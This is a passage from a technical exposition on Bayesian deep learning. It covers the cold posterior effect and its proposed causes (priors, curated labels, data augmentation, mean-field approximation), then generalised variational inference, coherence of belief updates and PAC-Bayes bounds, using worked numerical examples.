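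If the prior, the likelihood and the computation are all correct, ordinary Bayes gives the best forecasts on average, so an improvement from cooling is a sign that at least one of the three is wrong. Many researchers had already been cooling their posteriors. Wenzel and colleagues list earlier papers that multiplied the KL term by weights between 1/2 and 1/100,000, and one whose low temperature came from a programming mistake. They knew of no published Bayesian network that performed well at T = 1.

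Cooling narrows the posterior without moving its peak. In the sensor example the peak was wrong, so cooling only made the engineer surer of a wrong answer. The peak of a network's posterior, however, is usually a good network, close to what ordinary training with weight decay finds. The problem is the spread around the peak, so cooling can help even though the prior is bad. If the data hardly constrain most of a million weights, a draw from the posterior differs from the peak by about one prior standard deviation in each, a total distance of about √1,000,000 = 1,000 standard deviations. Cooling to T = 0.01 cuts that distance to about 100.

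If cooling the posterior improves the forecasts, its spread was harming them, but the improvement does not show why the posterior is too spread out. The prior may be poor, the likelihood may undercount the evidence, or the sampler may add noise.

Wenzel and colleagues first checked the sampler. On small networks with artificial data drawn from the prior and the model, T = 1 was best. The sampler also agreed closely with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slower method that corrects its own errors. They also found no fault with it when they ran diagnostics on the large networks.

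The evidence on the prior was mixed. The effect grew when they made simple networks wider or deeper, as one would expect if small faults in each weight's prior accumulate. But no choice of the prior's variance removed it. When they reduced the training data, ordinary Bayes deteriorated faster than ordinary training on the film reviews but more slowly on the photographs. They concluded that the prior was implicated but might not be the only cause.

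### Labels that several people agreed on

Aitchison (2020), in *A Statistical Theory of Cold Posteriors in Deep Neural Networks*, argued that the likelihood is mostly at fault. Benchmark curators discard ambiguous images, and the usual likelihood does not account for this. In his simplified model, S people label each image independently, and the image enters the data set only if they all agree.

Suppose a network gives a photograph a probability of 0.8 of being a cat. The probability that three people all call it a cat is 0.8³, or 0.51, so the correct likelihood is the usual one raised to the power 3. Using the usual likelihood counts each image as one label instead of three, and a temperature near 1/3 roughly corrects this. The correction is not exact because the discarded images also carry information and the test images went through the same selection.

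Aitchison tested the theory on Galaxy Zoo 2, a set of galaxy images that were each classified by about 50 volunteers. He took 12,500 galaxies at random and another 12,500 on which the volunteers agreed most, and trained on 2,500 from each group. Cooling changed the test error and the NLL by a factor of about three in the high-agreement group, but by only about 20 per cent in the random one. He then used CIFAR-10H, which supplies about 50 human labels for each of 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. Cooling helped a great deal when he trained on one label per image and very little when he trained on all the labels. When he replaced a growing share of CIFAR-10 labels with random ones, the effect of cooling disappeared and then reversed.

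Aitchison read this last result as evidence against the bad-prior explanation, since label errors should not change how well a prior suits the weights. But the result fits any explanation in which ordinary Bayes is too uncertain about the labels, because noisier labels make uncertain predictions more accurate, whether the excess uncertainty comes from the prior or the likelihood.

The CIFAR-10H result can also be explained by the extra weight that 50 labels per image put on the likelihood. Noci and colleagues removed the cold posterior effect on the same photographs without using those labels. They gave the single recorded class a probability of 0.9, spread the rest over the other classes, and multiplied the log-likelihood by 50. In another run they drew labels at random from the 50 available, and ten per image were enough to remove the effect. The weight on the likelihood therefore did not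 have to match the number of labellers.

Adlam and co-authors made a more general argument, also in 2020. According to Noci and colleagues, they showed that cooling can improve forecasts if the model overestimates the noise in the data. This happens even in Gaussian process regression, where the posterior has an exact formula and the sampler therefore cannot be the cause. Cooling would also help the engineer if she set her noise variance to 4 when it was really 1, since the ideal power on her likelihood would then be 4. In this account, carefully selecting labels is one way that data can end up less noisy than the model assumes.

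### Shrinking the training set

Noci and colleagues noticed that the rival accounts imply different results when data are scarce. If a bad prior is the cause, the effect should be stronger in small training sets, where the prior has more influence. If curation is the cause, the best temperature depends on the number of labellers and should not change with the number of training examples, n.

They used SVHN, a set of about 73,000 training photographs of house numbers. On the full set, T = 1 was close to optimal. They trained ResNet-20 networks with standard normal priors on random subsets of 4,096 to 32,768 images. For each subset size they ran a separate chain at each of six temperatures from 0.001 to 1, with three random seeds. They cooled the whole posterior, so only the subset size n changed the balance between prior and likelihood. They gave every subset the same number of weight updates,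 and later confirmed that giving the smaller subsets fewer updates made almost no difference.

Cooling now improved the forecasts, and it helped more as the subset got smaller. Noci and colleagues measured the improvement by dividing the NLL at the best temperature by the NLL at T = 1. They found the same pattern on IMDB and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. On CIFAR-10, however, cooling had almost no effect at any subset size. A bad prior alone does not explain the CIFAR-10 result, since the network and the prior were the same as for the house numbers.

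Noci and colleagues regard the result as a strong indication that the prior is at fault. This inference is weaker than it looks, because a likelihood that gives the data too little weight also does more harm in small samples. Suppose the engineer has a flat prior and treats each entry in her file as one reading when it is really the average of five. Her posterior variance after n entries is 1/n when it should be 1/(5n), so the ideal temperature is 1/5 for every n. Cooling to 1/5 improves her expected log score on the next single reading by 0.0049 if she has five entries and by 0.00006 if she has 50. The effect is nearly 80 times as strong in the smaller sample, although the prior does not cause it.

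The best temperature is therefore a better test than the strength of the effect. For the house numbers, it seemed to fall from close to 1 on the full set to well below 1 on the small subsets. But the best value is hard to locate when forecasts barely depend on the temperature, as on the full set.

A smaller experiment avoids this problem. Noci and colleagues drew points from two overlapping normal distributions in the plane, centred on (−1, −1) and (1, 1), and trained a network with one hidden layer of 20 units to tell them apart. The true log-odds are 2(x₁ + x₂), which such a network can represent exactly. Nobody had selected the labels, and the sampler used all the data at every step. The cold posterior effect still appeared and grew stronger as n fell. With 32 points, the boundary between the classes was more complicated at T = 1 than at T = 0.01. Since the likelihood was correct, the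 prior is the most likely cause, and the boundary suggests that it gave too much weight to complicated functions.

Noci and colleagues also produced the effect with data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of each image, and with simulated curation. To simulate curation, they trained a network on some of the images, used S copies of it to label the rest, and kept only the images on which all the copies agreed. The effect appeared when they selected the test images this way too, but not when they selected only the training images. They concluded that a bad prior, data augmentation and curation can each produce the effect alone, and they did not expect a single simple fix.

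### Data augmentation and long sampling runs

Image classifiers usually train on randomly flipped and shifted copies of each photograph, and Wenzel and colleagues followed this practice on CIFAR-10. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) reran Wenzel and colleagues' code without the altered copies, and the cold posterior effect disappeared.

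Izmailov and colleagues also computed network posteriors far more accurately than earlier work had, by running Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on the full training set across 512 specialised processors. Each sample for CIFAR-10 took about an hour, and the whole computation was equivalent to more than 60 million passes through the data. With T = 1 and no augmentation, the averaged forecast was right on 89.6 per cent of the test images. A single network from ordinary training scored 83.4 per cent, and an ensemble of 50 scored 88.5 per cent. On IMDB, T = 1 gave the best accuracy and the best NLL of the six temperatures they tried, which ranged from 0.03 to 10.

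They concluded that the effect is largely an artefact of augmentation. Kapoor and co-authors explained in 2022 how this happens. According to Marek, Paige and Izmailov (2024), in *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?*, the standard way of using altered copies undercounts the data, because it treats all the copies of a photograph as one observation although together they are more informative than a single image. This weakens the likelihood, and cooling restores some of its strength. Leaving out augmentation is unattractive because ordinary training with it takes the same type of network above 92 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10.

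Data augmentation cannot fully explain the effect either. Noci and colleagues saw the effect on small subsets of the data without augmentation, and Marek and colleagues report that Nabarro and colleagues still found it after building augmentation into the likelihood in a principled way.

The two groups also disagree about the film reviews, where neither used augmentation. Wenzel and colleagues found a clear effect and Izmailov and colleagues found none. Wenzel and colleagues used a prior variance of 1, while Izmailov and colleagues chose 1/40 by cross-validation, so a better prior may have removed an effect that a default prior caused. However, Izmailov and colleagues found that forecasts were fairly similar across a wide range of prior variances, and the two groups also used different samplers.

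According to Marek and colleagues, Zhang and co-authors showed that a cold posterior effect implies that the ordinary posterior is underfitting, meaning that it fits the data less closely than it should. This rules out explanations in which ordinary Bayes is overconfident, but it doesn't identify the cause, since a prior that favours the wrong functions and a likelihood that undercounts the evidence can both cause underfitting.

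### Trying other priors

If the normal prior is the problem, a better one should improve forecasts at T = 1. On the film reviews, Izmailov and colleagues obtained an accuracy of 86.6 per cent and an NLL of 0.311 with a normal prior, 86.3 per cent and 0.317 with a mixture of two normals, and 86.9 per cent and 0.304 with a logistic prior, which has heavier tails than the normal. They found no strong evidence that normal priors are particularly bad, and argued that the network's architecture does more than the prior on its weights to determine which functions are plausible.

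They also suggested why the prior's variance matters so little once it is large enough. A large variance favours networks that are nearly certain about every image, and a flexible network can fit the training labels while remaining nearly certain. The average prediction of many such networks can still be well calibrated because their individual predictions differ. For some test images, the correct class had a probability near 1 in one sample and near 0 in the next.

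Fortuin and co-authors obtained less reassuring results in 2021 with priors designed to resemble the weights that ordinary training produces. According to Noci and colleagues, heavy-tailed priors improved the forecasts of fully connected networks and weakened the cold posterior effect. In convolutional networks, the usual type for images, heavy-tailed priors could remove the effect, but the gains in performance were smaller. Priors in which neighbouring weights are correlated improved the forecasts of convolutional networks without weakening the effect. The findings also do not carry over reliably from small networks to large ones. *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (2022) notes that priors learned from data seem to reduce the effect in smaller models but increase it in larger ones.

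Marek and colleagues showed that the scale of a normal prior has little effect on the posterior's confidence. As they increased the scale for a ResNet-20, the average confidence of untrained networks rose from 10 per cent, a uniform guess among ten classes, towards certainty, but the posterior at T = 1 had low confidence at every scale. A cold posterior could reach 99 per cent confidence on the training images even when the prior's confidence was near 10 per cent.

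They therefore put a prior on the predicted probabilities instead. They started from the Dirichlet prior that Kapoor and co-authors had proposed, whose log density for predictions ŷ₁, …, ŷ_K is, apart from a constant,

(α − 1) × (log ŷ₁ + … + log ŷ_K).

With α below 1, the Dirichlet prior favours confident predictions without favouring any particular class. If α = 0.9 and there are ten classes, a prediction that gives one class 0.99 and shares the rest equally has about 46 times the density of a uniform prediction, and this factor applies to every training image. The density grows without limit as any of the probabilities approaches zero, so the weights have no valid posterior. Marek and colleagues fixed this with the DirClip prior, which clips the density at a maximum. At T = 1, it nearly matched the performance of a cold posterior. The prior can overwhelm the data early in training, so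 they started the sampler from a network they had already trained.

The DirClip results show that changing the prior can replace cooling. The normal prior may still not have been the original problem, because a prior that rewards confidence can also compensate for a likelihood that undercounts augmented images. For the same reason, a cold posterior effect doesn't measure how bad a prior is. A poor prior can also go undetected if we only check whether cooling improves predictions on test images that resemble the training images.

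### Weights that keep their prior

In Izmailov and colleagues' long runs, the estimated posterior standard deviation of most weights was close to the prior's. On the film reviews, where the network's weights far outnumber the reviews, the prior also accounted for most of the variation in the posterior density. The prior's variance may have little effect on forecasts for familiar inputs, but it still determines the spread of most of the weights.

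The consequences appeared when Izmailov and colleagues tested the networks on photographs with added noise, blur and other corruptions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Method | Ordinary test images | Corrupted test images |
|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 89.6 | 70.9 |
| Single network, ordinary training | 83.4 | 71.0 |
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 88.5 | 77.0 |
| Stochastic gradient sampling | 89.3 | 78.8 |
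| Mean-field variational inference | 86.5 | 75.4 |

The most accurate computation of the posterior gave the best results on ordinary images and the worst on corrupted ones. A poor approximation can't explain this, which leaves the model itself, including its prior, as the explanation.

A simplified case shows how the prior could be responsible. Suppose 100 pixels are black (value 0) in every training image, and each is connected by a weight to the same hidden unit. These weights never affect the fit, so their posterior is exactly the prior. If a corruption raises each of these pixels to 0.5, the unit's input changes by a different random amount in each network drawn from the posterior. With a prior variance of 1/5, this change has variance 100 × 0.5² × 1/5 = 5, or a standard deviation of 2.2. Ordinary training with weight decay shrinks the unused weights to zero, so the corruption doesn't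 change the unit's input. Cooling the posterior to T = 0.01 cuts the standard deviation to 0.22.

Real photographs seldom have pixels that are always black, but neighbouring pixels usually have similar values. The training images therefore hardly constrain how a network responds to large differences between neighbours, which noise creates. Izmailov and other co-authors gave an explanation of this kind in a separate 2021 paper on shifted inputs. This explanation is consistent with their finding that cooling made the networks much more robust to corruption, even though it was unnecessary on ordinary images.

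Posterior uncertainty about weights that the data do not constrain is reasonable. The fault is in the prior, which makes a strong response to an always-black pixel as plausible as a strong response to any other pixel. An analyst who thought about such pixels would probably expect the network to ignore them.

### Approximations that ignore the data

Long sampling runs take too much computation for most users of Bayesian neural networks, so they use mean-field variational inference, which gives each weight an independent normal distribution. Statisticians have long warned that this approximation makes the posterior too narrow. Coker and co-authors also showed in 2022 that as some mean-field networks become wider, their predictions return to those of the prior, even for inputs like the training data.

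Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026) explain in *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* how a similar failure arises in linear regression when the prior and likelihood are both correct. They prove that if the prior gives all weights the same variance, the mean-field forecast is at least as uncertain as the exact one, on average over inputs distributed like the training inputs.

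A simplified version of one of their examples has P weights, each with prior variance 1, and training inputs in which all P features are equal. The data then constrain only the sum of the weights. Suppose the data add a precision of 99 in that direction, so the exact variance of a forecast for an input of length 1 in the same direction is 1/(1 + 99) = 0.01. This small variance depends on correlations between the weights, which the mean-field family excludes. The best mean-field approximation gives each weight a variance of 1/(1 + 99/P), because it spreads the information about that one direction over all the weights.

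| Number of weights | Exact variance, input like the training data | Mean-field variance | Temperature that corrects it | Exact variance, input at right angles to the training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.020 | 0.51 | 1 |
| 1,024 | 0.01 | 0.91 | 0.011 | 1 |

With 1,024 weights, the mean-field forecast is almost as uncertain as the prior, and cooling to about T = 0.01 makes it match the exact forecast. This is a cold posterior effect in a model whose only flaw is the approximation. The mean-field variance is the same in every direction here, so the forecast is too confident for inputs at right angles to the training data. With two weights, the forecast variance for those inputs is 0.020 instead of the exact value of 1, and matching it would require raising the temperature to about 50.

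Odgers and colleagues found the same pattern in regressions on real data with 500 basis functions. The temperature that best matched the exact forecasts was below 1 for test inputs similar to the training data and higher, often above 1, for inputs unlike it. They also trained two small neural networks, with hidden layers of 16 and 512 units respectively, on points from a sine curve. Both fitted the data reasonably well, but the larger network's predictions were much less certain where there was data. They describe this as preliminary evidence that the mechanism also operates in neural networks.

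The mechanism cannot explain the results of Wenzel and colleagues or Noci and colleagues, who used sampling. It may explain why many users of variational inference found that reducing the weight on the KL term improved their forecasts. It also complicates the case for generalised variational inference, whose network experiments have used the same mean-field family. A forecast that stays close to the prior may be caused by the family rather than by the prior or the divergence.

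### Can an exact posterior be confident?

Even without approximation errors, it is unclear whether more data make a network's forecasts more certain when the network also grows. *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Make Confident Predictions?* (Fisher and Marzouk, 2025) studies this in networks with one hidden layer. It restricts the hidden layer's weights to a finite set of candidate settings and gives the final weights a normal prior. For each candidate, the network is a linear regression on the hidden layer's outputs, so its posterior can be computed exactly. The full forecast is a mixture of these regressions, weighted by how probable each one makes the training data.

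They first drew 200,000 candidates from a normal distribution. With 10 input features, up to 98 per cent of the candidates kept a non-negligible weight in some settings, so the data did little to distinguish them. With more features and about as many examples as hidden units, a single candidate often dominated. A few candidates dominated in a wider range of settings as the network and the training set grew, and forecasts that mixed fewer candidates tended to be more certain. On this evidence, the posterior does become more confident with more data. But 200,000 random candidates cover very little of the space of possible network weights, and the best-fitting one may have dominated only because the sample contained no others like it.

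Fisher and Marzouk therefore constructed 1,000 candidates that fit the training data equally well but gave different forecasts for new inputs. The variance of the forecast increased when the number of examples, the number of features and the width of the network increased in proportion. The engineer's sensors have a similar problem, since each new sensor adds an unknown along with its five readings. In Fisher and Marzouk's networks, however, the uncertainty grows even though the number of examples per hidden unit stays the same, because the number of weights, roughly the width times the number of features, grows faster than the number of examples.

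A posterior that remains this uncertain isn't overconfident, but its forecasts may be of little use, and their uncertainty depends on which candidates the prior allows. Fisher and Marzouk's second prior puts all its probability on settings that fit the training data equally well, which no analyst would do. Fisher and Marzouk leave the prior's effect on the variance and on the quality of the forecasts to future work.

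## Bayes' rule as an optimisation problem, and its generalisation

Reducing the weight on the KL term weakens the prior's influence but also narrows the posterior. Generalised variational inference instead replaces the KL term, which is possible because the Bayesian posterior is the solution to a minimisation problem.

### The posterior as a minimiser

Let q be any distribution over θ that an analyst might adopt after seeing the data y. Give it the score

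E_q[−log p(y | θ)] + KL(q ‖ p),

where p is the prior and lower scores are better. The first term is the expected loss, the negative log likelihood of the data averaged over q. It falls as q moves probability towards parameter values that fit the data. The second term is zero if q equals the prior and grows as q moves away from it.

The Bayes posterior has the lowest score of any distribution. The score is the weighted objective from the discussion of tempering with λ = 1. The tempered posterior is then the ordinary one and the constant Z is p(y), so the same algebra turns the score into

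KL(q ‖ p(θ | y)) − log p(y).

Only the first term depends on q, and it is zero only if q is the posterior, so the lowest possible score is −log p(y).

Imre Csiszár, and separately Monroe Donsker and Srinivasa Varadhan, published this result in 1975, and Arnold Zellner rediscovered it in statistics in 1988. Knoblauch, Jewson and Damoulas start from it in *An Optimization-centric View on Bayes' Rule* (2022), the published version of their 2019 preprint.

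The coin with three possible biases illustrates both terms. The prior gave a fair coin a probability of 0.8, and the tosses came up heads, heads, tails.

| Distribution q | Expected loss | KL from the prior | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prior | 2.213 | 0 | 2.213 |
| The Bayes posterior | 2.114 | 0.040 | 2.154 |
| Certain that the bias is 0.5 | 2.079 | 0.223 | 2.303 |
| Certain that the bias is 0.8 | 2.056 | 2.303 | 4.358 |

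Without the KL term, the best choice would be certainty that the bias is 0.8, after only three tosses. Without a penalty, the minimiser puts all its probability on the best-fitting parameter value for any loss and any amount of data, because an average of losses cannot be lower than the smallest of them. In *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?*, McAlinn and Takanashi (2026) also conclude from decision theory that an analyst who ranks distributions only by expected loss never has a reason to spread probability over several values. The spread of a posterior therefore comes from the penalty, so changing the penalty changes the stated uncertainty.

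A sceptic could object that the Bayes posterior solves infinitely many other minimisation problems, such as minimising any divergence between q and the Bayes posterior itself. Knoblauch and colleagues answer that such problems are circular, because the analyst needs the posterior to state them. The score above uses only the prior, the data and the likelihood.

### Any loss in place of the likelihood

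Nothing in the derivation requires the loss to be a negative log likelihood. Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013), in *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*, let the analyst choose any loss l(θ, x) that measures how badly θ fits an observation x. The minimiser is then

q(θ) ∝ p(θ) exp(−l(θ, x₁) − … − l(θ, xₙ)),

provided the right-hand side has a finite total. Researchers call it a Gibbs posterior or a generalised Bayes posterior. The parameter no longer has to index a model of the data. It is whatever value would minimise the average loss over the whole population, such as the median if the loss is |θ − x|.

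Suppose the engineer's five readings are 1.7, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1 and 20, where the last is a recording error, and her prior is nearly flat. The normal likelihood with noise variance 1 gives a 95 per cent interval from 4.66 to 6.42, far from the true offset of 2. With the absolute loss, the posterior peaks at the median reading, 2.0, and the interval runs from 1.36 to 3.04.

The width of that interval is partly arbitrary. If she measured the loss in tenths of a unit, each loss would be ten times as large, and the interval would shrink to between 1.86 and 2.14, with the peak still at 2.0. A freely chosen loss has no fixed scale, unlike a negative log likelihood, whose scale is fixed because probabilities must add up to one. Jewson therefore warns that a Gibbs posterior need not give meaningful uncertainty, and that the analyst must calibrate the loss, usually by choosing a multiplier like the w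 used in tempering.

McAlinn and Takanashi show when a Gibbs posterior is also an ordinary Bayes posterior. The integral of exp(−l(θ, x)) over all possible observations x must be finite and the same for every θ. The absolute loss meets this condition because the integral is always 2, and it corresponds to the Laplace likelihood. If the engineer caps each reading's loss at 3, exp(−l) never falls below e⁻³, however distant the reading. The integral is then infinite, so no likelihood corresponds to the capped loss.

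For such cases, McAlinn and Takanashi distinguish a belief posterior, which describes what the analyst believes given a model, from a decision posterior, which is a distribution chosen because it scores well. Unlike p(y) in ordinary Bayes, the normalising constant of a decision posterior cannot be used as evidence for one model over another. If the engineer adds 1 to the capped loss of every reading, her posterior does not change, but the constant shrinks by a factor of e⁵.

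### Freeing the loss, the divergence and the family

Bissiri and colleagues kept the KL divergence and optimised over all probability distributions. Knoblauch and colleagues also allow other divergences and restricted sets of distributions, because they think standard Bayes depends on three assumptions that machine learning usually violates.

The first is their requirement that a prior exactly represent the analyst's best judgement. The usual normal prior for a neural network does not meet this standard because it implies that one setting of the weights is more plausible than any other and that the weights in different layers are unrelated, both of which researchers know to be false.

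The next assumption is that some parameter value makes the likelihood match the process that generated the data. Large models often fit typical data well but handle outliers badly. Adding parameters to make the likelihood more flexible may help, but it also gives the prior more influence if the number of observations stays the same.

The last assumption is unlimited computation. Under favourable conditions, the computation needed for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo grows with the number of parameters d as d^(5/4), and for simpler samplers as d². Mean-field approximations need less computation, but Knoblauch and colleagues think most of them barely deserve to be called approximations of the posterior.

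Knoblauch (2024), in *Post-Bayesian Machine Learning*, illustrates the contrast with a data set of Boston house prices. Harrison and Rubinfeld used it in 1978 to study how air pollution affects what people will pay for a house. For a question like that, an expert can design the model, write down a prior for each coefficient and compute the posterior accurately. Machine learning researchers use the same data to test whether a new algorithm predicts better, and their model is a neural network with a normal prior and a coarse approximation to the posterior.

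In their generalisation, which they call the Rule of Three, the posterior is the distribution q in a permitted set Π that minimises

E_q[ℓ(θ, x₁) + … + ℓ(θ, xₙ)] + D(q ‖ p).

The analyst chooses the loss ℓ, the divergence D and the set Π. A divergence here is any function that is never negative and is zero only if the two distributions are the same. When Π is a variational family, which a computer can search, the method is generalised variational inference (GVI). Many existing methods are special cases:

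| Method | Loss for each observation | Penalty | Permitted distributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Bayes | −log p(x ∣ θ) | KL | All |
| Power posterior, w below 1 | −log p(x ∣ θ) | KL ÷ w | All |
| Composite likelihood | −log p(x ∣ θ), with a separate weight for each observation | KL | All |
| Gibbs posterior | Any | KL | All |
| Standard variational inference | −log p(x ∣ θ) | KL | A variational family |
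| Power variational inference, w below 1 | −log p(x ∣ θ) | KL ÷ w | A variational family |
| Gibbs variational inference | Any | KL | A variational family |
| GVI | Any | Any divergence | A variational family |

Only GVI allows a penalty other than KL or a multiple of it.

Knoblauch and colleagues derive the form of the objective from two axioms. The first is that a posterior solves an optimisation problem whose objective increases with the expected loss and with the divergence from the prior. The second is that the rule for combining these two quantities is always the same, whatever the data, prior, loss, divergence or permitted set, and that it gives the Bayes posterior when the divergence is KL and all distributions are allowed. They conclude that the rule must be addition. (An increasing function of the sum would also do, but it has the same minimiser.)

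The 2019 preprint had three axioms and concluded that the loss and the divergence should be added by ruling out the other three arithmetic operations. One axiom required that adding a constant C to the loss leave the posterior unchanged. Multiplying the loss by the divergence violates this, because the constant adds C × D(q ‖ p) to the objective. Subtracting the divergence would favour distributions q further from the prior.

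The first axiom assumes that a posterior is the solution to an optimisation problem, which someone who defines a posterior as a conditional probability would not accept. Neither axiom gives a reason to prefer one divergence to another, so a GVI posterior can satisfy both and still represent too much or too little uncertainty.

### Does each part repair one fault?

Knoblauch and colleagues also prove a result they call a modularity theorem. If the data, the prior and the permitted set are fixed, an analyst must change the loss to gain robustness to a wrong likelihood, and must change the divergence to gain robustness to a wrong prior, or to get different uncertainty, without changing the parameter of interest. The permitted set addresses the third complaint, since more computing power allows a larger set.

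The parameter of interest here is the value that minimises the loss, and the posterior mean is an estimate of it. Multiplying the engineer's KL term by 0.2 changes the divergence. This moved her posterior mean from 0.33 to 1.00, but the value that minimises her loss stayed at 2. With few data, changing the divergence therefore changes the estimate as well as the uncertainty around it.

The parts also overlap. Tempering the likelihood is the same as reweighting the KL term, so an analyst can describe a power posterior as a repair to the likelihood or to the prior penalty. Restricting the permitted set to a mean-field family can make forecasts too uncertain even if the prior and the likelihood are both correct, as Odgers and colleagues showed for regression. An analyst who sees only that the forecasts are too uncertain cannot tell from the theorem which part to change, or whether a particular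 change will help.

### Computing the posterior by gradient steps

A variational family describes each distribution by a list of numbers κ, such as a mean and a standard deviation for every weight. Gradient descent starts from some κ and repeatedly moves it a short distance in the direction that lowers the objective fastest.

For the engineer's original problem, with five readings averaging 2 and the prior N(0, 0.2²), the family of normal distributions with mean m and standard deviation s contains the exact posterior. The slopes of the standard objective are

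30m − 10 for the mean, and 30s − 1/s for the standard deviation.

The descent starts at the prior, with m = 0 and s = 0.2, where the slopes are −10 for m and 1 for s. Subtracting 0.01 times each slope gives m = 0.10 and s = 0.19. The next step gives m = 0.17 and s = 0.186. After ten steps, m is 0.32, close to the exact posterior mean of 0.33. To use another divergence, the engineer would change only the part of each slope that comes from the penalty.

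In a neural network nobody can write the expected loss as a formula, so the computer estimates its slope by sampling. Let L(θ) be the total loss. The slope of E_q[L(θ)] with respect to κ equals the average over q of

L(θ) × (the slope of log q(θ) with respect to κ).

At each step, the algorithm draws a random batch of observations and several settings of the weights from the current q. It computes the batch loss for each setting, scales it up to the full data set, multiplies it by the slope of log q, and averages the results. It then adds the slope of the divergence and updates κ.

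The slope of the divergence often has an exact formula, for example when the prior and q are both normal and the divergence is KL or one of several alternatives. If there is no formula, the computer must estimate it by sampling as well. The estimate is biased when the divergence is a nonlinear function of an average, such as its logarithm.

Existing software is easy to adapt to the method. Knoblauch and colleagues adapted a program for deep Gaussian processes, which feed the output of one Gaussian process into the next, with fewer than 100 lines of Python. Finding the best q is harder. The objective has a single minimiser if all distributions are allowed and the divergence is strictly convex in q, but within a variational family there may be several local minima, and gradient steps can stop at a poor one.

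### Other divergences in ordinary variational inference

Researchers used divergences other than KL in variational inference before GVI, but for a different purpose. Yingzhen Li and Richard Turner's Rényi variational inference (2016) minimises a Rényi divergence between q and the exact posterior, whereas the divergence in GVI is between q and the prior.

This difference is decisive when the prior is misspecified. In the sensor example, the normal family contains the exact posterior, 0.33 ± 0.18. Li and Turner's method returns that posterior whichever divergence it uses, because the divergence is zero there. The method is a way to approximate the posterior more faithfully, so it reproduces the effect of a bad prior, whereas GVI aims at a different distribution.

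Knoblauch and colleagues also argue that changing the divergence used to measure distance from the exact posterior can have unwanted effects. They simulated 100 observations from an equal mixture of two normal distributions centred on 0 and 2. Swapping the two centres does not change the likelihood, so the exact posterior has two equally high peaks. They approximated it with a family of single-peaked distributions.

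Li and Turner's method centred its approximation between the peaks, on a locally worst parameter value, and its forecasts missed the two clusters in the data. Standard variational inference and GVI each centred on one peak and forecast well. But the experiment used an approximating family too simple for the posterior and a well-specified prior, so it does not test whether GVI corrects a bad prior.

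Knoblauch and colleagues prove that standard variational inference gives the best distribution within any given family under the original Bayesian objective. They accept that other methods often perform better in practice, and infer that those methods implicitly optimise a more suitable objective.

### Two batches or one

The main objection to replacing KL is that the result can depend on how the analyst divides the data. Bissiri and colleagues require that updating on two observations in turn, using the first posterior as the prior for the second update, give the same answer as updating on both together. They call this property coherence. A Gibbs posterior has it because each observation multiplies the distribution by a factor exp(−l), and the order of multiplication does not matter.

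Other penalties can fail badly. Suppose two hypotheses, A and B, each have a prior probability of 0.5, and the penalty is the total variation distance, which is 1 for each unit of probability moved. Each of two observations has a loss 0.6 lower under A than under B.

- After one observation, moving an amount δ of probability from B to A saves 0.6δ in expected loss and costs δ in penalty. The best choice is to move nothing.
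- With both observations together, moving δ saves 1.2δ and still costs only δ. The best choice is to move everything, so A has a probability of 1.
- If the analyst updates on one observation at a time, the first changes nothing. The second then starts from 50:50 again and also changes nothing.

The same evidence either makes her certain or leaves her beliefs unchanged, depending on how she processes it. With the KL penalty, the probability of A is 0.646 after the first observation and 0.769 after both, whether she updates once or twice.

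The inconsistency can be smaller. With the Rényi divergence that Knoblauch and colleagues favour and α = 0.5, the probability of A is 0.745 if she updates once and 0.758 if she updates twice.

Bissiri and colleagues prove that coherence requires KL if the penalty is a g-divergence, which averages some convex function of the ratio q/p over the prior. *Valid belief updates for prequentially additive loss functions arising in Semi-Modular Inference* (2022) notes that an earlier paper by Bissiri and Walker proved the result under weaker conditions. A multiple of KL is also coherent, which allows for the learning rate w.

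McAlinn and Takanashi arrive at KL by requiring instead that when a problem splits into two independent parts, the posterior splits in the same way. Among divergences of the same type, only multiples of KL add up correctly across the parts. This argument does not exclude the Rényi divergence, which is outside this class and also adds up across independent parts, but the two-hypothesis calculation shows that it fails coherence.

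*Coherent Information Deletion* (2026) applies coherence to removing data from a posterior, for example when someone withdraws consent. With a KL penalty, the analyst can divide the posterior by the factor that the withdrawn observation contributed. But in the two-hypothesis example with the total variation penalty, she cannot recover the 50:50 distribution from a posterior that is certain of A.

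### Does coherence matter if the prior is wrong?

Knoblauch and colleagues reply that it is reasonable to require coherence only if the prior is well specified and computation is unlimited. GVI is meant for cases where these assumptions fail, so they regard its freedom to violate coherence as an advantage.

Users of mean-field networks have already lost exact coherence, even with a KL penalty, because their posterior can depend on whether they process observations together or one at a time. Suppose an analyst gives two weights independent standard normal priors and observes first their sum and then the first weight alone. Both observations equal 2 and have noise variance 1. Standard mean-field inference on both together gives posterior means of 1.20 and 0.40 for the two weights. Updating on one at a time gives 1.11 and 0.67, because the first approximation discards the correlation between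 the weights.

An analyst might choose a weak penalty because she does not trust her default prior. But her posterior after the first batch contains real evidence, so she has no reason to distrust it as much when it becomes the prior for the next batch. She can avoid this problem by refitting to all the data from the original prior whenever new observations arrive. The result then does not depend on the order of the observations.

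The drawback of this solution is that the posterior no longer summarises everything she has learned. Suppose a colleague made the first observation yesterday and passed on only his posterior. With KL, she could use it as her prior and lose no information. With the total variation penalty, she would need the observation itself, and the answer would depend on whether she counted it as data or as part of her prior.

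Distrust of the prior does not by itself justify giving up coherence either. Bissiri and colleagues require the updating rule to be coherent for every prior, good or bad. Raising the likelihood to a power above 1 reduces the prior's influence and preserves coherence, although it makes the posterior too narrow. The reply removes one reason for insisting on KL, but the case for another divergence must rest on evidence that it gives better estimates or better uncertainty quantification when the prior is wrong.

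### A guarantee that needs no true prior

PAC-Bayes theory supplies a different justification for posteriors of this form. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".) It gives upper bounds on how badly a model will perform on new data, and its bounds do not assume that the prior expresses anyone's beliefs. In a well-known bound due to David McAllester, the loss lies between 0 and 1 and the observations are independent draws from the same process. For any prior chosen before seeing the data, with probability at least 1 − ε and for every q at once,

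average loss on new data ≤ average loss on the n observations + √[ (KL(q ‖ p) + log(2√n/ε)) / (2n) ].

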